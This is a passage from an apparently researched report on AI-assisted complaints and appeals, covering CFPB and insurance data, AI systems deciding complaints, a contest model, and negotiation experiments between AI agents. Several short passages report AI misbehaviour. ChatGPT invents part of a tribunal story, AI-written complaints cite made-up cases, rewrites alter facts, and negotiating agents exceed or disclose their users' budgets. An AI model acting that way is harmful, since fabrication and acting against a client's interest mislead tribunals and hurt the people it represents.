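Any success rate for AI-written appeals should be compared with the outcomes of appeals in general. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed official figures for two large groups of patients. Its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and gives some figures for traditional Medicare.

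| Type of denial | Denials that led to an appeal | Appeals that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, payment for treatment already given (2024) | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation (2024) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation (2022) | 6.4% | 28.7% |

An 80% success rate on appeals would be much higher than usual for people with HealthCare.gov plans, but no higher than usual for people with Medicare Advantage. Success rates also vary by insurer. Among large Medicare Advantage companies, they ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. A tool that served only Centene's members could therefore report a 95% success rate without improving their appeals at all.

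Even a comparison within one insurer could mislead, because people who use an AI tool have chosen to appeal and may have better cases than those who give up. The company offering the tool can also specialise in treatments that insurers often end up covering. It may also not know how most of its appeals end. If half of 1,000 users win, and 40% of the winners but only 20% of the losers report back, the company will hear of 200 wins and 100 losses and may announce a success rate of 67%.

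Selection can also make a useful tool look worse than it is. If 100 patients with strong cases appeal and 80 win, the success rate is 80%. If an easy tool persuades 200 more people with weaker cases to appeal, and 70 of them win, the rate falls to 50% even though almost twice as many patients get their treatment. The number of additional people who win would be a better measure, but calculating it requires knowing how many would have appealed and won without the tool.

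### Complaints about banks and credit bureaus

Much better data exist for complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that passes people's complaints to financial companies and requires the companies to respond. The company being complained about decides whether to offer relief, and an employee usually makes that decision. The CFPB publishes many of the complaints and their outcomes.

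*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. A commercial detection program estimated the probability that AI had helped write each one. Shin and colleagues classed a complaint as AI-assisted if that probability was 99% or more, and as human if it was 5% or less. By this measure, the AI-assisted share rose from almost nothing before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024.

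In one study, companies gave relief in 49.3% of AI-assisted complaints submitted after ChatGPT's release and 39.9% of human-written ones from the same period, a difference of 9.4 percentage points. Relief includes refunds and other payments, as well as non-monetary remedies such as a correction or a change to loan terms. Some accounts of the study give other figures, possibly because they rely on an earlier version, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023).

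AI assistance was probably more common than 9.8%, since the strict threshold leaves out many texts written partly with AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method to estimate the share of AI-assisted text across all complaints, without classifying each one. It estimates that share at 15.3% of CFPB complaint text in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. The method wrongly attributed 1.5% of the text from before ChatGPT existed to AI. It also misses heavily edited AI text, so *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reports the same figures, suggests reading them as a lower bound.

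Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI assistance in areas where fewer people have a university degree, at 19.9% against 17.4% elsewhere in the third quarter of 2024. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that AI can help disadvantaged people, because new technology usually spreads first among the better educated. But the figures are for areas rather than individuals, so the people using AI in each area may still be its better-educated residents. Use was lower outside the most urban areas, at 10.9% compared with 18.2%.

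### Why the difference need not be causal

AI-assisted complaints may have succeeded more often for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 may have been unusually persistent or kept better records. They may also have complained about problems that companies are more willing to fix.

They may also have complained about different companies. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 176,942 CFPB complaints about current and savings accounts and found that the company's identity predicted the outcome better than any other category in the data, including the issue and the customer's state. Bank of America typically paid money in 30% to 50% of cases, while Capital One generally paid in fewer than 15%, and later in fewer than 5%.

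Differences like these could produce the whole gap even if AI had no effect. For example, if one company gives relief in 60% of cases and another in 30%, and the first receives 64% of AI-assisted complaints but only 33% of human ones, the success rates will be about 49% and 40%, almost exactly what Shin and colleagues observed. Nothing suggests that AI users were this concentrated among generous companies, but the study does not list the company among the adjustments in its main analysis.

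The analysis adjusts for the month, the state, the financial product, the type of problem, some characteristics of the customer's area and a numerical summary of what each complaint says. To deal with differences they could not measure, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables. This method relies on something that makes people more likely to use AI but has no other connection with whether they get relief. They used the share of households in the customer's postcode area with internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted the use of AI.

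With this method, AI assistance raised the chance of relief by an estimated 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). A simpler analysis that adjusted only for time and about 200 types of problem implies an increase of about 5 points for someone with a 40% chance of relief. The size of the estimate therefore depends a good deal on the adjustments, though it is positive in all of them.

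The method fails if internet access or language affects relief other than through AI use. Shin and colleagues looked for such a connection in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found none. This supports their estimate, but the connection could have appeared later. As they acknowledge, AI may have led people to complain who would never have done so before, and their cases may differ from the usual ones. Areas with many of these new complainants could have a different mix of complaints after 2022 even if their earlier complaints were typical.

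The results also suggest that, without AI, the people who used it would have been less likely than others to get relief. Shin and colleagues therefore describe AI as an equaliser. That interpretation depends on the same assumptions as the 6.9-point estimate, and it applies only to people who complained and allowed the CFPB to publish what they wrote.

### The same facts in better prose

Shin and colleagues then ran three experiments to test whether better writing alone could have this effect. For the first two, they had ChatGPT rewrite 20 real complaints to be clearer, more coherent or more professional while keeping the facts the same. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company. Each read five complaints about different matters and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they were to offer money.

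In the first experiment, 301 participants rated the edited complaints 0.31 points higher. In the second, 303 people with university degrees who had worked in finance rated them 0.32 points higher. In an earlier pilot, people rated real complaints whose outcomes the researchers knew, and those that had received money scored about 0.53 points higher than those that had not. ChatGPT's editing therefore raised ratings by more than half the gap between successful and unsuccessful complaints, although the pilot and the experiments did not use the same set of complaints.

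The edited complaints in those experiments were longer than the originals. In the third experiment, Shin and colleagues used new complaints, edited only for clarity, with edited versions about as long as the originals. They again recruited people with experience in finance. The effect fell to 0.17 points among 406 participants. Length may explain part of the earlier effect, but the changes in the complaints and the type of editing could also have contributed to the drop.

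Because the researchers randomly chose which complaints each participant read, these experiments give good evidence that presentation affects people's first reaction to a complaint. They are weaker evidence about what a company would pay, because the participants were not spending their own or an employer's money and could not check the customer's account to see what had happened. An employee who can see that the bank charged a fee twice needs to rely less on how well the customer describes it.

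If the effect carries over to real companies, it helps the individual customer but reflects badly on the process. Two people overcharged by a bank in the same way should get the same refund, however well they write. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts consistently, and that the CFPB build writing help into its complaint form so that everyone can use it.

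### When an AI system decides the complaint

Some companies now use AI systems to sort or resolve complaints, and writing style may have a different effect when no person reads the letter. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested three such systems: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible outcome. The systems chose between doing nothing, offering a non-monetary remedy and paying money.

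For the main test, Priest took 1,000 CFPB complaints, had two AI models each rewrite every complaint in 36 styles, and told them to keep every fact. The styles imitated writers who differed in age (older or younger), location (urban, suburban or rural), education (with or without university) and social status (low, middle or high).

Complaints in the style of older, better-educated and higher-status writers got slightly more generous treatment. For each of the three systems, the groups differed by less than 0.5 percentage points in how often they received money.

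Decisions on individual complaints varied more than these averages show. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the systems made different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If a formal style wins money for 20 of 1,000 customers who would otherwise get none, and loses it for 18 others, the gap between styles is 0.2 percentage points, but 38 people get a different decision.

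These percentages also look more serious because the systems rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of the versions, and its decisions differed in 3.8% of comparisons. So if one version of a complaint won money, another version chosen at random had about a 22% chance of winning none, or about 28% with GPT-5-mini. Rewriting caused only part of this variation, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a different remedy when given the same text again.

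Priest broke down how Jev's estimated probability of a payment varied between versions of the same complaint. The consistent effects of the imitated writer accounted for only 1.6% of the variation, while 47% came from which of the two models rewrote the complaint. A customer's choice of AI advocate might therefore matter more than the education or status her own style reveals, though she would have no way to tell in advance which advocate's style would suit the company's system.

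### Facts compared with style

Priest also varied the facts by having an AI model write two versions of 200 complaints. The strong version had a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and in the weak version the problem was her own mistake or something she had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the strong version. The difference between the strong and weak versions was 49 times the largest gap between groups for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

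The multiples understate how much style matters to one person, because they compare a drastic change in the facts with average gaps between groups, in which gains and losses have cancelled out. They still show that these systems respond mainly to what a complaint alleges, whether or not it is true. The AI model had made up the bank errors, and the systems had no account records to check them against.

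Presentation seems to have influenced Shin's participants more than Priest's systems, but the two studies compared different kinds of text. Shin and colleagues compared customers' original writing with an edited version. Priest compared AI-written versions with each other, so even the style of a poorly educated writer was imitated by a model. A confused and incomplete letter might do much worse with an AI system than any of those 36 versions.

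An AI advocate can also change facts by accident while improving the style. When Priest had two other AI models check a sample of the rewrites, one flagged 3.3% of them for a change that could affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%. The models often disagreed about which rewrites were faulty, so the true rate is uncertain. Most of the differences in decisions remained after Priest removed the suspect rewrites. But even a 3% chance that a rewrite has changed an important fact is a good reason for a customer to read the letter before sending it.

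### Rewriting every complaint in one style

A company could try to remove the influence of style by having one AI system rewrite every complaint before another AI system decides it. Priest tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions of 500 complaints in plain, neutral and polite language, with the events in chronological order.

When GPT-4o-mini then decided the complaints, its education gap fell by 94% and its social status gap by 87%. Priest measured these gaps on a scale that counts no action as 0, a non-monetary remedy as 1 and money as 2. The gaps in how often people received money fell less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for social status. The system remained just as sensitive to the facts. A repeat test with new decisions on 100 of the complaints was too small to confirm the improvement.

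The same rewriting worked badly for Jev, replacing a small bias toward older and better-educated writers with a bias of about the same size toward younger and less educated ones. A company that adopts a standard style because it worked with one decision system could therefore create a new bias in another.

Rewriting did not make individual decisions noticeably more stable either. Each rewrite is another wording of the complaint, and the decision may depend on it. Priest also tried three standard styles and took the majority decision, which reduced disagreements about money only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. So if every customer's complaint were in the same polished style, people of different backgrounds might be treated more equally on average, but an individual could still lose because of how the complaint was phrased.

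### Getting an appeal filed

Where few people challenge decisions, an AI advocate may help most by getting more people to file. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, and patients appealed about 470,000 of these denials. If better letters raised the success rate from 80.7% to 90%, about 44,000 more appeals would succeed. If an easy tool instead raised the share of denials that patients appeal from 11.5% to 20%, there would be about 350,000 more appeals. Even if only 40% of these succeeded, that would add 140,000 successful appeals. The 40% is an assumption, since nobody knows how strong the cases are among people who don't appeal.

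Many of those people do not know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with plans like those on HealthCare.gov knew they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. A free letter and fax service deals with several obstacles, but it reaches only people who look for it. Insurers could reach far more people by linking to such a service in their denial letters, but they have little reason to.

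Better presentation helps people who already complain. The best estimate of the benefit is the 6.9 points for CFPB complaints, where a company employee reads the letter and has wide discretion. Presentation would probably matter less in a dispute over a fixed income limit or a missing document, where the person needs the document more than a persuasive argument. KFF reports that 25% of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denying in-network claims were administrative, including missing information and duplicate claims, while 5% were lack of medical necessity.

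Finding such a gap, or a rule that the insurer has misapplied, should help an appeal more than improving its style. A tool that reads the policy and the denial letter together can do some of this. Karau also thinks AI can infer insurers' unwritten rules from many of their decisions, which would help where the letter gives no useful reason. In the HealthCare.gov data, 36% of the reasons for denial were listed only as "other". But neither the CFPB figures nor the insurance figures separate advocates that found a new fact from those that only improved a letter, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

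The tools also start from whatever the patient uploads, while the most useful evidence may be in the insurer's records. According to ProPublica, most Americans who face a denial have the right to request their claim file, which can include internal messages, case notes and recordings of phone calls. Some patients have had denials overturned after recordings showed that the insurer's staff had introduced errors into their cases. An advocate that requested and read this file for every client would do more than the current letter-writing services. In Priest's test, an invented bank error was enough to win money because the AI systems were given only the complaint. An insurer can check its own records, so a patient who alleges an error will usually need the recording that proves it.

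## What happens when both sides use AI of unequal strength

The CFPB figures show how complaints fared after customers began to use AI, but banks and insurers can use it too, with far more resources. Critics of AI advocates therefore warn of an arms race in which both sides produce far more argument than before and the same side still usually wins. But if AI makes it easier to appeal, companies may have less reason to refuse valid claims in the first place.

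### A model of the contest

Economists have a standard model for contests in which each side spends money to improve its chance of winning. Suppose a patient and an insurer dispute a $5,000 claim, and each buys effort, such as research or pages of argument. The patient buys x₁ units at a cost of c₁ each, and the insurer buys x₂ units at c₂ each. The patient's chance of winning is her share of the total effort:

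P = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

Each side keeps buying until one more unit would cost more than it adds to that side's expected winnings. For a claim worth V, the patient stops when V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁, and the insurer stops when V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂. Dividing the first equation by the second gives x₂/x₁ = c₁/c₂, so if effort costs the patient ten times as much, the insurer buys ten times as much of it. Her chance of winning is then

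P = c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

The table applies this to the $5,000 claim.

| Situation | Cost per unit (patient, insurer) | Units bought (patient, insurer) | Each side spends | Patient wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | $10, $1 | 41, 413 | $413 | 9% |
| Only the patient has AI | $1, $1 | 1,250, 1,250 | $1,250 | 50% |
| Both have AI | $1, $0.10 | 413, 4,132 | $413 | 9% |

If an AI advocate cuts the patient's cost per unit of effort to a tenth, her chance of winning rises from 9% to 50%. If the insurer's cost per unit also falls to a tenth, her chance returns to 9%. Both sides then spend the same as at the start but produce ten times as much. If a unit is a page, somebody has to read about 4,500 pages instead of 450.

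Spending is highest in the middle row, where the sides are evenly matched, because each extra page then has the most influence on the result. The patient and the insurer together spend $2,500 on a $5,000 claim.

So far the model ignores whether the insurer was right. Adding a weight m for merit makes each unit of the patient's effort count m times as much as one of the insurer's:

P = m·c₂ / (m·c₂ + c₁)

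With the original costs of $10 for the patient and $1 for the insurer, a patient whose case has a weight of 10 wins 50% of the time, and one whose case has a weight of 100 wins 91%. A patient with a poor case, with a weight of 0.1, wins 1%. If an advocate lowers the patient's cost to $1, the patient with a weight of 10 wins 91% of the time and the one with the poor case wins 9%. The advocate helps both patients, but it adds 41 percentage points to the better case's chance of winning and 8 to the poor one's.

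The weight depends on the reviewer as well as the case. It is high if the reviewer opens the file and finds the billing error, but closer to 1 if they only skim both submissions. An arms race can therefore hurt people with good cases even if neither side gains on the other. Suppose both costs fall tenfold and the reviewer reads less carefully because there are more pages, so the weight m drops from 10 to 3. The patient's chance of winning then falls from 50% to 23%.

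### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone with a dispute pursues it, but fewer than 1% of denied claims in HealthCare.gov plans led to an appeal. A patient who would never have appealed had no chance of winning, so even a 9% chance is an improvement for her. The model also assumes that the patient can spend $413 whenever that would be worthwhile, but she may not have the money, or may be too ill to spend an evening on the dispute.

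In the model, more effort always helps, but in a dispute over a missing document it soon stops making a difference. The arms-race result depends on reviewers continuing to reward volume, so it should be strongest in disputes over discretion or medical judgement and weakest where a reviewer can look up the answer.

The two sides may also value the claim differently. The treatment may be worth far more to the patient than its price, while the insurer may worry that paying one claim will oblige it to pay hundreds of similar ones. The model also omits delay, settlement offers and any cost to the reviewer.

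The most important omission in the arms-race argument is deterrence. The argument starts after the insurer has refused the claim and takes the number of wrongful refusals as given, but deterrence could reduce that number.

### When a wrongful refusal stops paying

Suppose an insurer refuses valid claims for $5,000 each (all figures here are invented). If 1% of patients appeal and half of the appeals succeed, the insurer pays 0.5% of the claims and keeps an average of $4,975 per claim. If AI advocates raise the share who appeal to 40%, and 60% of the appeals succeed, it pays 24% of the claims and keeps an average of $3,800 per claim.

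Refusing the claim is still profitable for the insurer because at worst it pays the claim late, and most of the time it does not pay at all. Answering appeals reduces the profit only slightly. At $200 per appeal, the average cost is $80 per refusal when 40% of patients appeal, and the insurer's own AI system would reduce that cost. Appeals alone can't make wrongful refusals unprofitable unless nearly every patient appeals and wins.

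A fine for each wrongful refusal could remove the insurer's gain from refusing valid claims. If reviewers reverse a share q of refusals, the insurer gains nothing on average from refusing a $5,000 claim when the fine is 5,000 × (1 − q)/q dollars, on top of paying the claim.

| Patients who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Insurer keeps on average | Fine that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | $4,975 | $995,000 |
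| 40% | 60% | $3,800 | about $15,800 |
| 100% | 60% | $2,000 | about $3,300 |

No regulator would fine an insurer almost a million dollars over one $5,000 claim, but a regulator might well fine it $3,300. Penalties therefore work much better when appeals are common, so AI advocates and penalties together could achieve what neither would alone.

Fines would also make the insurer fight harder. With a fine of $15,800, the insurer has about $20,800 at stake in each appeal, while the patient still has $5,000. In the contest model that leaves out merit, with equal costs, the patient's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 19%. If the patient received the fine, both sides would again have equal stakes. But paying fines to patients would attract more weak appeals, and because reviewers sometimes reverse correct refusals, an insurer might start paying claims it should refuse.

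The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between customers and financial firms, charges a similar fee. According to City AM's *Government overhauls FOS to curb ‘quasi-regulator’ role*, a bank pays nothing for its first three complaints in a year and £650 for each one after that. Because the fee applies to complaints whatever their merit, it deters bad decisions only indirectly. It also gives the bank a reason to pay small claims without merit, since settling a £300 complaint early is cheaper than paying £650 to defend it. With an AI advocate, a customer could make such a complaint in minutes.

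### How insurers use AI

American health insurers widely adopted AI before most patients had an AI system to write their appeals. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford University policy brief (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2024 survey of large insurers in 16 states. It found that 84% used AI for some operational purpose, 37% used it for prior authorisation and 44% used it for deciding claims. Vendors also sell doctors and hospitals tools that gather medical records, fill in the insurer's forms and draft appeals. Some vendors sell shared systems to both sides.

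Mello and colleagues do not think escalation is inevitable. Insurers approve most prior authorisation requests, so software could approve the clear ones at once and leave staff more time for the rest. But cheaper reviews also lower the cost of denying or delaying care, and insurers have reasons to do both. Mello and colleagues also note that there is little concrete evidence of how well any of these tools work, so nobody can yet say which effect is larger.

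Insurers often say that a medical professional makes the final decision to deny. According to Mello and colleagues, software may have already selected and summarised the evidence for that person, who then starts with an impression of the right answer. A longer appeal makes this worse, because a reviewer with no time to read forty pages will rely more on the summary. The reviewer would then be judging the insurer's AI summary of an appeal written by the patient's AI, and any error in the summary would count against the patient.

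Some of the tools that help doctors appeal denials predict which ones the insurer is likely to overturn, based on its past decisions. If an insurer has rejected nearly every appeal for a certain treatment, the tool predicts that a new appeal will fail, and the doctor concentrates on other patients' appeals. This can give the insurer a reason to keep denying that treatment, whether or not its policy covers it.

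Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, expects insurers to respond to better appeals by improving their own AI. In a November 2025 interview for *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* (Rogin, Mufson and Immell), she welcomed the new appeal tools but said that patients and doctors lack the insurers' resources. She most fears that insurers will use past claims data to identify people who are unlikely to appeal, or to live long enough to finish an appeal, and refuse their claims.

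If insurers did this, appeals would no longer deter them from refusing claims. In the invented example, the insurer keeps an average of $3,800 per refusal because it can't tell which 40% of patients will appeal. If it could identify the other 60% and refuse only their claims, it would keep the full $5,000 per refusal, no matter how good the other patients' appeals might be. An advocate that automatically appealed for every client would remove this advantage, at least among people who had one.

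Oliva's warning is a prediction, and she offers no evidence that any insurer selects patients this way. Insurers would have the data and the motive to do it, and she describes the regulation of their AI as very light. She prefers rules that prevent unlawful denials, because those do not depend on patients winning an arms race with insurers.

### More cases at courts, tribunals and ombudsmen

The clearest sign so far that contesting a decision takes less effort is the number of cases people file. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal for workplace disputes, received just over 30,000 applications a year until 2023 and 44,075 in 2024/25, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims* gives a projection of 50,000 to 55,000 for 2025/26. Claims that an employer dismissed someone for an unlawful reason,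 such as having made a complaint, have risen by 123% since 2022, compared with 40% for ordinary unfair dismissal claims, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026).

The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, considers AI the main cause of the increase. In a speech reported in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he called this "the only reasonable inference" because so many applications contained typical AI language. QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026) reports that he also says developments in the labour market do not explain the increase. When he tried ChatGPT, it prepared an application and a witness statement in under ten minutes, but invented part of the story. He also thought AI improved access to justice, because a dismissed employee can use it to learn within minutes that the Commission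 exists and that she has 21 days to apply.

His inference is plausible, but AI may not account for the whole increase. In research for the Commission, about 40% of the applicants surveyed said they had used AI to prepare or manage their case. If the same share held across 50,000 applications, 20,000 would involve AI, which is about the size of the increase. AI could then explain the whole increase only if almost none of those people would have applied without it, and many surely would have. But AI's effect could be larger than this suggests, because the survey may have missed some users, and some people may learn of the Commission from a chatbot and then write the application themselves.

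*The New Pro Se* (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in American federal courts between 2008 and 2025. The share of cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards, and the increase remained after adjustment for earlier trends. The study also looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints from two categories of case where the rise was especially large. Excluding those on standard forms, it attributed 13.9% of the later complaints to AI, after subtracting the share that the same method flagged before such tools existed.

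The rise of 5.61 percentage points is about a third of the later rate, so 13.9% looks too small to account for it. The method may well miss AI text that people have edited, and it does not detect people who used a chatbot only for advice. But other causes probably contributed. The AI-flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, which fits the idea that AI brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out of court.

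British public bodies describe a similar increase in volume, and much longer documents. According to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, a complaint to a local council used to be about two pages long and is now often ten times that. Employment tribunals received 14,000 new claims from individuals between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. Haines's *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* reports that the public services ombudsman for Wales received a record 3,500 complaints in a year, and that her staff had to put new cases in a queue. Her office blamed AI, partly because chatbots sent people to the ombudsman before they had complained to the public body.

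LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service expects 228,600 complaints in 2026/27, 15% more than it had budgeted for, and 273,100 the year after. The service names AI as one cause, alongside the cost of living. Both forecasts are above the roughly 205,000 cases forecast for 2025/26 but below the more than 305,000 received in 2024/25, according to figures in Baxter's *FOS looks to resolve 245,000 cases in 26/27*. Claims companies contributed much to that earlier peak by filing complaints about car finance and unaffordable loans in bulk.

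A rule change for claims companies shows how strongly the cost of filing affects the number of cases. In April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging professional representatives £250 per case and refunding £175 if they won. They filed 4,300 cases between July and September 2025, down from 37,100 in the same months of 2024, and reviewers upheld a larger share of them, according to IFA Magazine's *Financial Ombudsman Service continues to see a fall in cases*. Part of the fall came from the financial regulator's pause on the handling of car finance complaints. Complaints from everyone else rose from 36,600 to 42,000. Some of those people may have filed their own complaints, perhaps with a chatbot's help, because a claims company would no longer do it for them.

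An AI advocate lowers the cost of bringing a case, the opposite of what the £250 charge does, so it will probably lead to more cases of lower average quality. Courts are less exposed to this increase because they usually charge claimants a fee. In England and Wales the fee ranges from £35 for the smallest claims to £10,000 for the largest, according to National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints*. Complaints to an ombudsman or a council are free.

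### Delay

A modest rise in cases can cause long delays if the office that hears them does not grow. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 appeals a month and receives 1,200. After a year it has 2,400 undecided appeals, and a new one waits almost two and a half months to be heard. After two years the wait is nearly five months.

Between April and June, the employment tribunals concluded fewer cases than they received, and they had 70,000 open at the end of June. At fewer than 14,000 a quarter, they would need more than fifteen months to clear those even if nobody filed another. The Fair Work Commission has also begun to miss its targets for deciding cases within twelve weeks. Hatcher says that hopeless cases have become harder to identify quickly because AI makes them look plausible, and that this takes time away from people with good cases.

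Delay usually favours the decision-maker, which keeps the money in the meantime. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, argues that regulators underestimate how hard it is for a person to contest a decision. She has to find the right procedure, collect evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support, and a job she was wrongly refused may go to somebody else. An AI advocate can make it easier for its client to find the procedure and collect evidence, but it also adds to the queue, which lengthens the wait for everyone, including people who filed without one.

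### How institutions have responded

Reana Steyn, the head of South Africa's National Financial Ombud, says that people now use AI to write complaints and that financial institutions also use it to reply. She says her office receives complaints of 150 or 200 pages, often with invented court cases. According to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*, her staff still write their own responses, and complainants often reply with another long AI-written document.

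This closely resembles the last row of the contest model, in which both sides write much more and win as often as before. *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations* reports that when Steyn was asked how often AI had improved a complainant's prospects, she answered "none, as far as I am aware". That is an impression, however, and her staff probably notice AI only when it is used badly, because a short, accurate complaint written with AI would look like any other.

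Other offices use AI for their own reading and administration. Some British councils use it to summarise information and draft replies, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*, and the Financial Ombudsman Service plans to rely on it to become more productive. The Fair Work Commission uses AI to sort proposed workplace agreements and pick out those that may need attention, but rules out generative AI for decisions, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*. Sorting dismissal claims would be riskier, because software that put an employee's claim at the back of the queue would be making a second automated decision about her, and she might never learn of it.

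Tribunals and ombudsmen have also changed their procedures. The Fair Work Commission has required parties to disclose their use of AI since October 2026, and Hatcher has asked for wider powers to dismiss weak cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service gained new grounds for dismissing complaints and is testing a registration stage, in which staff check that a complaint is complete and within the service's powers before anyone investigates it. Mondaq's *FOS Confirms Next Phase Of Redress System Reforms* reports that more than 20% of the service's cases currently go back to an earlier stage after the investigation has begun.

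AI advocates could be useful at a registration stage, since a capable one can supply missing documents in minutes. Wider powers to dismiss cases are riskier, because they could shut out people with good but unusual cases. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has taken a more lenient approach to requests for public information. It tells authorities in its guidance that a request drafted by AI is still a request, though they may refuse repeated near-identical ones.

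Except for the councils, none of these bodies made the decisions that people were disputing. They want fewer pages to read, whereas an insurer or bank wants fewer successful claims. Both may introduce the same disclosure rule or registration form, so a customer will find it hard to tell a reasonable limit from an obstacle.

### Experiments with unequal agents

The contest model assumes that a stronger system wins more often. Several experiments have tested this in price negotiations with AI agents acting for both sides. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over cars, electronic devices and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of what the item had cost.

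Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of unequal strength by having DeepSeek-R1, the strong agent, negotiate against three weaker models. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. A weak agent buying from a strong one paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have, and a weak agent selling to a strong one received 7% to 14% less.

The 2% loss matters because even the strong buyer got an average discount of only about 6%. The two weakest buyers got about 3%, roughly half of what a good negotiator could have won. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property dominates the figures. All the models are now old. The choice of the seller's agent affected the price much more than the choice of the buyer's.

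Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with the opponent's skill. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, while the most careful models did so in under 1%. Other buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted an offer close to it, sometimes above the retail price. An AI advocate could make the same mistake by telling an insurer the lowest settlement its client would accept.

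Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents of unequal strength in trades of real belongings. The company interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then let agents trade for them without further instructions. In two of four parallel markets, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20.

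The people with the weaker agent did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. If these results carry over to disputes, a patient with a weak advocate won't see that she needs a better one and can't make up for its weakness with better instructions.

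*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated bargaining between companies in a supply chain, suggests that a weak agent's main problem may be the value it wastes. The strongest models lost about 1% of the value available in a deal. The weakest lost about 9%, more than half of it because they failed to agree or accepted deals they should have refused. In several of the conditions tested, a more capable model won its side a share that was only slightly larger, or no larger. For an advocate, avoiding mistakes such as rejecting a good offer may therefore matter more than out-negotiating the insurer's system.

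### How far bargaining resembles an appeal

When two people haggle over a bicycle, no rule makes $65 the right price rather than $38. Any price they both accept will do, so the negotiators' skill decides how they divide the gain. In the contest model, merit has no weight here and m is 1. An appeal, however, is supposed to depend on merit. A claimant whose income is below the limit is entitled to the benefit, however badly her advocate argues.

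If a document can prove the point, m may be very large. If m is 1,000 and the patient's effort costs ten times as much as the insurer's, she still wins 99% of the time. We can learn very little about such a case from the experiments on prices. The debate experiments by Engels and colleagues are more relevant. In those, more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading a judge.

Many appeals fall between these extremes. A company deciding whether to refund a fee as a gesture of goodwill has wide discretion, and its reviewer may be swayed by a persistent or polished appeal. Some answers to whether a treatment is medically necessary are better than others, but two competent doctors may still disagree. The more freedom the reviewer has, the more the dispute resembles bargaining, and the more a difference in strength between the two sides' agents is likely to affect the result.

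Strong cases can also involve bargaining, because they may settle before review. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of winning $5,000, so that her appeal is worth $4,000 on average before costs, and the insurer offers $2,500. A good advocate would reject the offer or ask for more. A weak one that misjudged her chance as 40% would value the appeal at only $2,000 and tell her to accept. If she accepts, the reviewer never sees the case and can't rule for her on its merits. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation, so this risk is serious even where the rules are clear.

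### Who gets a strong advocate

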